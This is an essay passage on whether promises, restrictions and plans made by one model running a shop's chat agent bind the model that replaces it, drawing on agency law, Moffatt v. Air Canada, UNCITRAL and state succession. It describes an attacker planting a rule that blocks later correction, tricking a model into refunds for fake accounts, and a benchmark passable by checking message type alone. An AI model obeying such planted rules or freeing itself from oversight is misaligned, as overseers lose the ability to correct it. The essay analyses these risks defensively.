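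For remote workers and chat staff, the log is also a means of surveillance. An employer that keeps it to investigate accidents could also use it to time each person's answers, and workers under that pressure might answer before they have looked properly. American aviation law offers a useful precedent. It bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, although the board can release relevant parts of the transcript. A company could similarly open individual recordings only after an incident or a complaint, and identify staff by number in the ordinary log, as Robin's does.

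Workers may also need the record to defend themselves. A log containing only the Austin worker's "No" would make the worker look solely at fault. If it also contained the question, the picture on the screen and the delay, it might show that the question was badly worded or the image was frozen. A company that records its workers' answers should therefore also record what its system showed them, and let the workers see both.

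## Should a commitment made under one controller bind the next?

A log can show that model B received the kettle promise when it took over as Robin, the shop's chat agent, but not whether model B has to keep the promise. That depends partly on the kind of commitment, and a good way to tell the kinds apart is to ask who could cancel the commitment.

### Promises, restrictions and plans

A promise gives an outsider a claim. If Robin promises a customer a refund, only the customer can release the shop from that promise. A restriction limits what the agent may do. If a manager bans Robin from explaining appliance repairs because a customer got an electric shock while following Robin's advice, that manager, or someone with equal authority, can lift the ban. A plan is something the agent has chosen to do but owes to nobody, such as answering the oldest messages first.

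The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans are useful because people don't keep reconsidering them. A new controller therefore has some reason to continue an inherited plan, but wrongs nobody by changing it. A plan can become a promise if the agent tells an outsider about it. "I'll reply by Friday" describes a plan, but a customer who stays home on Friday because of it has grounds for complaint if no reply comes.

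Who owes what was promised is a separate question from what the next controller must do. Suppose the kettle cost $80, model A validly promised a full refund, and model B may approve refunds only up to $50. The shop owes the customer $80 whichever model is running. Model B must not exceed its limit by paying the refund, but it must acknowledge the promise and pass it to someone who can approve the payment. Model B must also obey the repair ban, even though that ban involves no promise by the shop to an outsider.

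### Why a change of staff does not cancel a promise

If a shop assistant agrees to a refund in the morning and then goes home, the shop still owes the money in the afternoon. Whoever takes over the counter has to pay it out, though neither worker owes it personally.

The shop may owe the money even if the assistant broke the shop's rules. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. A limit that the shop never mentioned to its customers doesn't make their belief less reasonable.

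An impostor cannot create this authority alone. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, the principal must have caused the belief that the agent had authority, and the person who relied on that belief must have been justified in doing so. A shop causes the belief when it puts Robin on its own website, but not when a thief puts a false Robin on a copy of the website.

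Apparent authority can also outlast a handover. Under the American Law Institute's rule, it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Suppose the shop replaces model A at two o'clock but forgets that A still answers messages on an old help page. If A promises a customer something there at three, the customer has no way to know about the change, so the promise may bind the shop.

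Judges developed these rules for human agents. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), a law firm article, quotes a comment in the Restatement that treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions. On this view, Robin has no authority of any kind while a model is writing its replies, and the shop itself makes the promise through a tool. Replacing the model, like replacing a telephone, doesn't change what the shop owes. But the noon employee is an agent in the legal sense, so the name Robin covers both a tool and an agent in one day.

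Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue for using agency law as a list of problems to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority, rather than applying it directly to software. They would solve many of these problems through engineering. This works well for payments, because software can refuse any refund above $50, but less well for promises, because the model can still tell a customer that she will receive $80.

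### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known chatbot case also involved a change from software to humans. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that contradicted this.

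According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction the day before flying home. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

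Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision does not show how much protection a well-written disclaimer would give.

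The employees who handled the claim knew the real policy, but this did not help the airline because Moffatt had already bought the tickets on the chatbot's advice. The tribunal used the price the employee had given on the phone. The award therefore relied on one controller's statement about who could claim and another's statement about the price.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract or had apparent authority. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and would have paid $979.48 at the reduced fare, taxes included. The tribunal awarded the $650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

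That legal basis might not help the kettle customer. She had already bought the kettle when Robin made its promise. If she has only waited six hours for her money, she has lost almost nothing by believing Robin. She would have a real loss if she had thrown the kettle away or missed the return deadline because she thought the matter was settled.

A contract claim would not require such a loss. In the United States, an agreement to change a contract for the sale of goods can be binding even if the customer gives nothing new in return. Because her kettle arrived cracked, she may also be entitled to a remedy regardless of what Robin said.

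The case is weak authority for anything broader. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal dealt with responsibility for the chatbot in a single paragraph, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

### Rules on electronic agents

American statutes prevent a company from escaping a contract merely because no human was involved. Under West Virginia's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a version of a law that nearly every state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person. Two electronic agents can also form a contract with each other, even if no human knew what they were doing.

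The federal rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, is similar but applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. Other law determines when an action is attributable.

Under the uniform act, a customer who orders the wrong quantity from a website can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct the mistake. She must report the mistake promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for the goods, and not have benefited from them. If the seller's software makes the mistake, the seller has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

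The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. It is a template for national laws and has no force until a country enacts it.

UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For Robin, these all point to the shop under either model, even if another company runs the models. The shop may have a claim against that company under rules outside the Model Law. The Model Law does not settle whether the shop is liable, because attribution establishes only whose action it was.

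### Excessive promises and obvious mistakes

An $80 refund that exceeds a secret limit looks ordinary to the customer, so it probably binds the shop. If the noon employee promised it, the shop can discipline the employee for exceeding their authority, but it can't take the money back from the customer for that reason. If Robin promises $8,000 for an $80 kettle, the customer should realize something is wrong.

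An optional article of the Model Law deals with such mistakes. The customer may not rely on an automated action if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the test is what the shop could have expected at the time of the action. So model B's later discovery that model A misread the refund rules would not be enough to release the shop.

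A shop whose tests had shown model A making improper promises would struggle to meet the article's first condition. Skipping the tests would hardly help, because a shop that put an untested model in front of customers could not easily call its surprise reasonable.

Several disputes have ended without a ruling on these points. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot issued a code for an 80 percent discount. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and typed the code into the comments. The owner canceled the order and returned the deposit. The customer's position looks weak because the discount was so large and the system had already rejected the code.

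Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car for $27,162.79, then honored it after journalists called. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who chose to honor the wrong prices his software had quoted. Both businesses may have been protecting their reputations, so their choices are poor evidence of what the law requires. Regulators could also add pressure. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, the head of Utah's consumer protection division warns that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse deceptive practices.

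A Chinese court ruled that a company did not have to honor its chatbot's promise to pay a user. The chatbot gave the user, named Liang, false information about admissions, then said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost in the first instance. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the court reasoned that AI cannot make a legally recognized expression of intent, so the chatbot's output was not a binding offer.

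The result seems right, but that reason is too broad, because it would also excuse a shop from honoring an ordinary refund promised through its own service channel. It would have been enough to say that nobody could reasonably think the developer had authorized its chatbot to bet 100,000 yuan on an answer.

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on such matters beforehand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. The kettle customer lacks the bargaining power to negotiate terms, so she depends on the general law.

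### Reasons to bind the next controller

A broken promise can harm people who relied on it, as Moffatt did by buying tickets. But reliance doesn't explain why a customer who has lost nothing should still get her refund.

Fairness covers her case better. The shop chose to let model A speak for it and gains when a promise calms an angry customer. The shop also decides when to replace the model, so if promises ended with each replacement, it could cancel the expensive ones by installing an update. The customer could not protect herself, because she sees only the name Robin.

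The shop also benefits from being able to commit itself. Suppose each new model has an 80 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's promises, independently of the others. A promise that must last through four replacements then has a 41 percent chance of being kept. If such an agent offered a supplier a two-year agreement, the supplier would demand a better price or refuse.

This argument is weaker for the agent's plans than for the shop's promises, since the chance that Robin will answer messages in a different order doesn't make anyone outside the shop pay more.

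### Reasons to let the next controller depart from it

What the next controller newly learns is enough to change a plan, but only some kinds of new knowledge excuse breaking a promise. If model B works out that the refund will cost more than the shop expected, the customer should still get it, because the promise was meant partly to protect her from such second thoughts. But if model A promised a replacement kettle by Friday and the shop then learns that those kettles catch fire, the shop should break the promise and return the money.

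Some commitments should never have been made. An attacker might trick model A into promising refunds to hundreds of fake accounts, or a model might commit the shop to something that would hurt other people. A successor that treats every inherited commitment as binding makes these mistakes permanent.

The most serious danger is that a controller could commit the agent never to accept correction. Suppose an attacker controls Robin for a minute and adds the rule "ignore any later change to these rules". If the next controller had to respect that rule, nobody could correct Robin for as long as it ran. Whoever supervises the agent therefore needs the power to remove any commitment it has made about how people may supervise it. Promises to customers can still be kept, since the shop can shut Robin down and still pay what it owes.

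Zhao and Zhao's design for agents that continue after their models are replaced limits which commitments a successor inherits. A commitment made in conversation enters the agent's memory only through explicit rules about what to retain. This keeps a stray remark by an old model from binding the new one, but the shop could lose a genuine promise if the rules failed to capture it.

The agent must also be able to tell an authorized change from an attempted takeover. Zhao and Zhao's benchmark for agent identity includes the agent's lasting commitments in its contract and tests whether the agent accepts authorized changes and rejects others. The authorized changes arrived as system messages and the others as user messages, so an agent could pass by checking only the message type and not who sent it. Such an agent would accept changes from an attacker who could write system messages.

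### When a government changes

States have faced the same problem for much longer. A new government normally inherits its predecessor's debts and treaties, even after a revolution, because international law treats the state as the party that made them. The shop is like the state in this respect, and its models and employees are like successive governments.

The Tinoco arbitration of 1923 tested the rule. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and left in 1919, and the restored government passed a law canceling his contracts. Britain brought claims on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica even though it had come to power illegally. He still rejected both claims. The bank had known that the money was for Tinoco's personal use abroad, and Tinoco's government had not followed its own constitution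 in granting the oil company's concession.

In 1927 the jurist Alexander Sack proposed a broader exception for "odious" debts. In the usual modern version, a debt does not pass to the next government if the people did not consent to it, the money did not benefit them, and the lender knew both facts. Courts have not accepted the exception as a general rule, even though it seems deeply wrong to make people repay money that a dictator borrowed to oppress them. Lenders fear that new governments would use the exception to escape ordinary debts, and decent governments might then have to pay more to borrow.

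The exception helps Robin's shop less than it might hope, because the shop chose model A, whereas a population under a dictator did not choose its ruler. The nearest equivalent to the dictator is an attacker who takes over the agent. Even then, the lender's knowledge matters in Sack's test, much as the customer's does in the Model Law, so a customer who innocently accepted an ordinary refund from a hijacked Robin is not like a bank that financed a dictator's escape.

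Governments can also revoke commitments lawfully. The Paris climate agreement lets a country withdraw on one year's notice, and the United States gave notice in 2019 and again in 2025. Under domestic law, a later legislature can usually change its predecessor's policy, but the government may have to pay for the consequences. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress abolished an accounting treatment that regulators had promised them.

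The continuity rule applies only while the state survives. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the two new countries divided its debts roughly two to one, by population. A new state that emerges from colonial rule is generally free to reject the old ruler's treaties. The equivalent for Robin would be the sale of the shop. An American company that buys only another company's assets often leaves the debts with the seller, so selling the shop can threaten the customer's refund in a way that changing the model does not.

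### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a case in which the change happens inside one person. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and to regard the man who begs as someone else.

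Years later the husband does ask. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel bound to the young man she married, and that the older man cannot release her. For an agent, the young man corresponds to the old model, the older man to its replacement, and the wife to a person or program that protects the old model's preferences.

The case seems to favor binding the successor, perhaps largely because readers approve of the young man's ideals. If a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, then grew kinder with age and asked her to release him, many people would want her to agree. If so, they are judging which self is better and giving little weight to which came first. An operator can't assume that the earlier model is the better one.

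The young Russian also differs from model A in that the land was going to be his, while Robin's refunds belong to the shop. A model that tried to bind its successor would be more like an employee who makes colleagues swear never to change the filing system. The shop's owner could reasonably make a lasting commitment, such as a permanent refund guarantee, but model A could not do so on its own authority.

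The Russian also doesn't promise the peasants anything. He restricts his own future conduct, so his case is more relevant to restrictions than to debts to outsiders. If he had sold the land and taken the buyer's money, the buyer's claim would not depend on whether the Russian's ideals had changed. The kettle customer's claim likewise doesn't depend on whether Robin is still the same agent.

Whatever an operator thinks of the wife's dilemma, it can copy the Russian's method of requiring a second person's consent so that his later self could not act alone. The shop could require a manager's approval before any model lifts the repair ban. Unlike the wife, the manager should be free to approve when there is a good reason.

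### Three possible rules

A shop could adopt one of three simple rules for all inherited commitments. The table applies each to the $80 refund, the repair ban and a harmful secret. In the last case, a supplier tells Robin that a batch of kettles can catch fire, and model A promises not to tell anyone.

| Rule | $80 refund | Repair ban | Secret about the kettles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything binds | The customer is paid | The ban stays, along with any that a model invented | Model B must help to hide the danger |
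| Only recorded and authorized commitments bind | Payment depends on the shop's log and its private limits | The ban stays if someone recorded it | The secret stays if a manager approved and recorded it |
| The successor may revoke with notice and compensation | The customer gets the money or its equivalent | The model can free itself | The danger can come out, but the supplier gets a warning and a payment |

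Making every commitment binding protects customers most, but it would also enforce the $8,000 mistake. Requiring a record and authorization avoids that, and it suits instructions inside the shop, where managers control both. But it is unfair to customers, who can't write in the log or see the limits. If model A fails to record the refund, the shop should bear the consequences.

Revocation with compensation makes little difference to the refund, because fair compensation for not paying $80 is about $80. It is more useful for promises of goods or services, such as the promise of a replacement kettle that turns out to be dangerous.

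The repair ban shows why a successor should not have a general right to revoke earlier commitments. The ban protects future customers whom nobody can identify, notify or compensate. A model that revoked it would also be lifting a limit on its own conduct. A safer rule would keep the ban until someone with authority lifts it.

Model B may not know whether an inherited restriction is real, since summaries sometimes contain restrictions that nobody imposed. It can obey the restriction while it asks a manager. Suppose the restriction has a one in twenty chance of being real, and breaking a real one would cause $10,000 of harm. The expected loss from ignoring it is $500, so a delay that costs $20 is worth accepting. Once a manager confirms that nobody imposed the restriction, the shop should delete it so that later models don't have to ask again.

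None of the three rules works well for the secret. A manager's approval cannot make it right to hide a fire risk from customers, and courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to conceal serious wrongdoing. Advance notice would give the supplier time to destroy evidence, and the supplier deserves no compensation for losing a secret it had no right to keep.

The shop therefore needs a different rule for each kind of commitment, and every rule needs an exception for serious harm. The shop owes its customers whatever Robin reasonably appeared entitled to promise them, even if no one recorded the promise. Restrictions last until someone with authority lifts them, and the next controller may change plans.

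The exception needs a limit, because a user could invent a story about wrongdoing to make Robin reveal another customer's address. Model B should stop helping to hide the fire risk and should not tell anyone that the kettles are safe. It should tell a manager who had no part in the promise what the supplier said, or tell a safety regulator if the shop has authorized it to. A person can then check the story before the shop publishes it.
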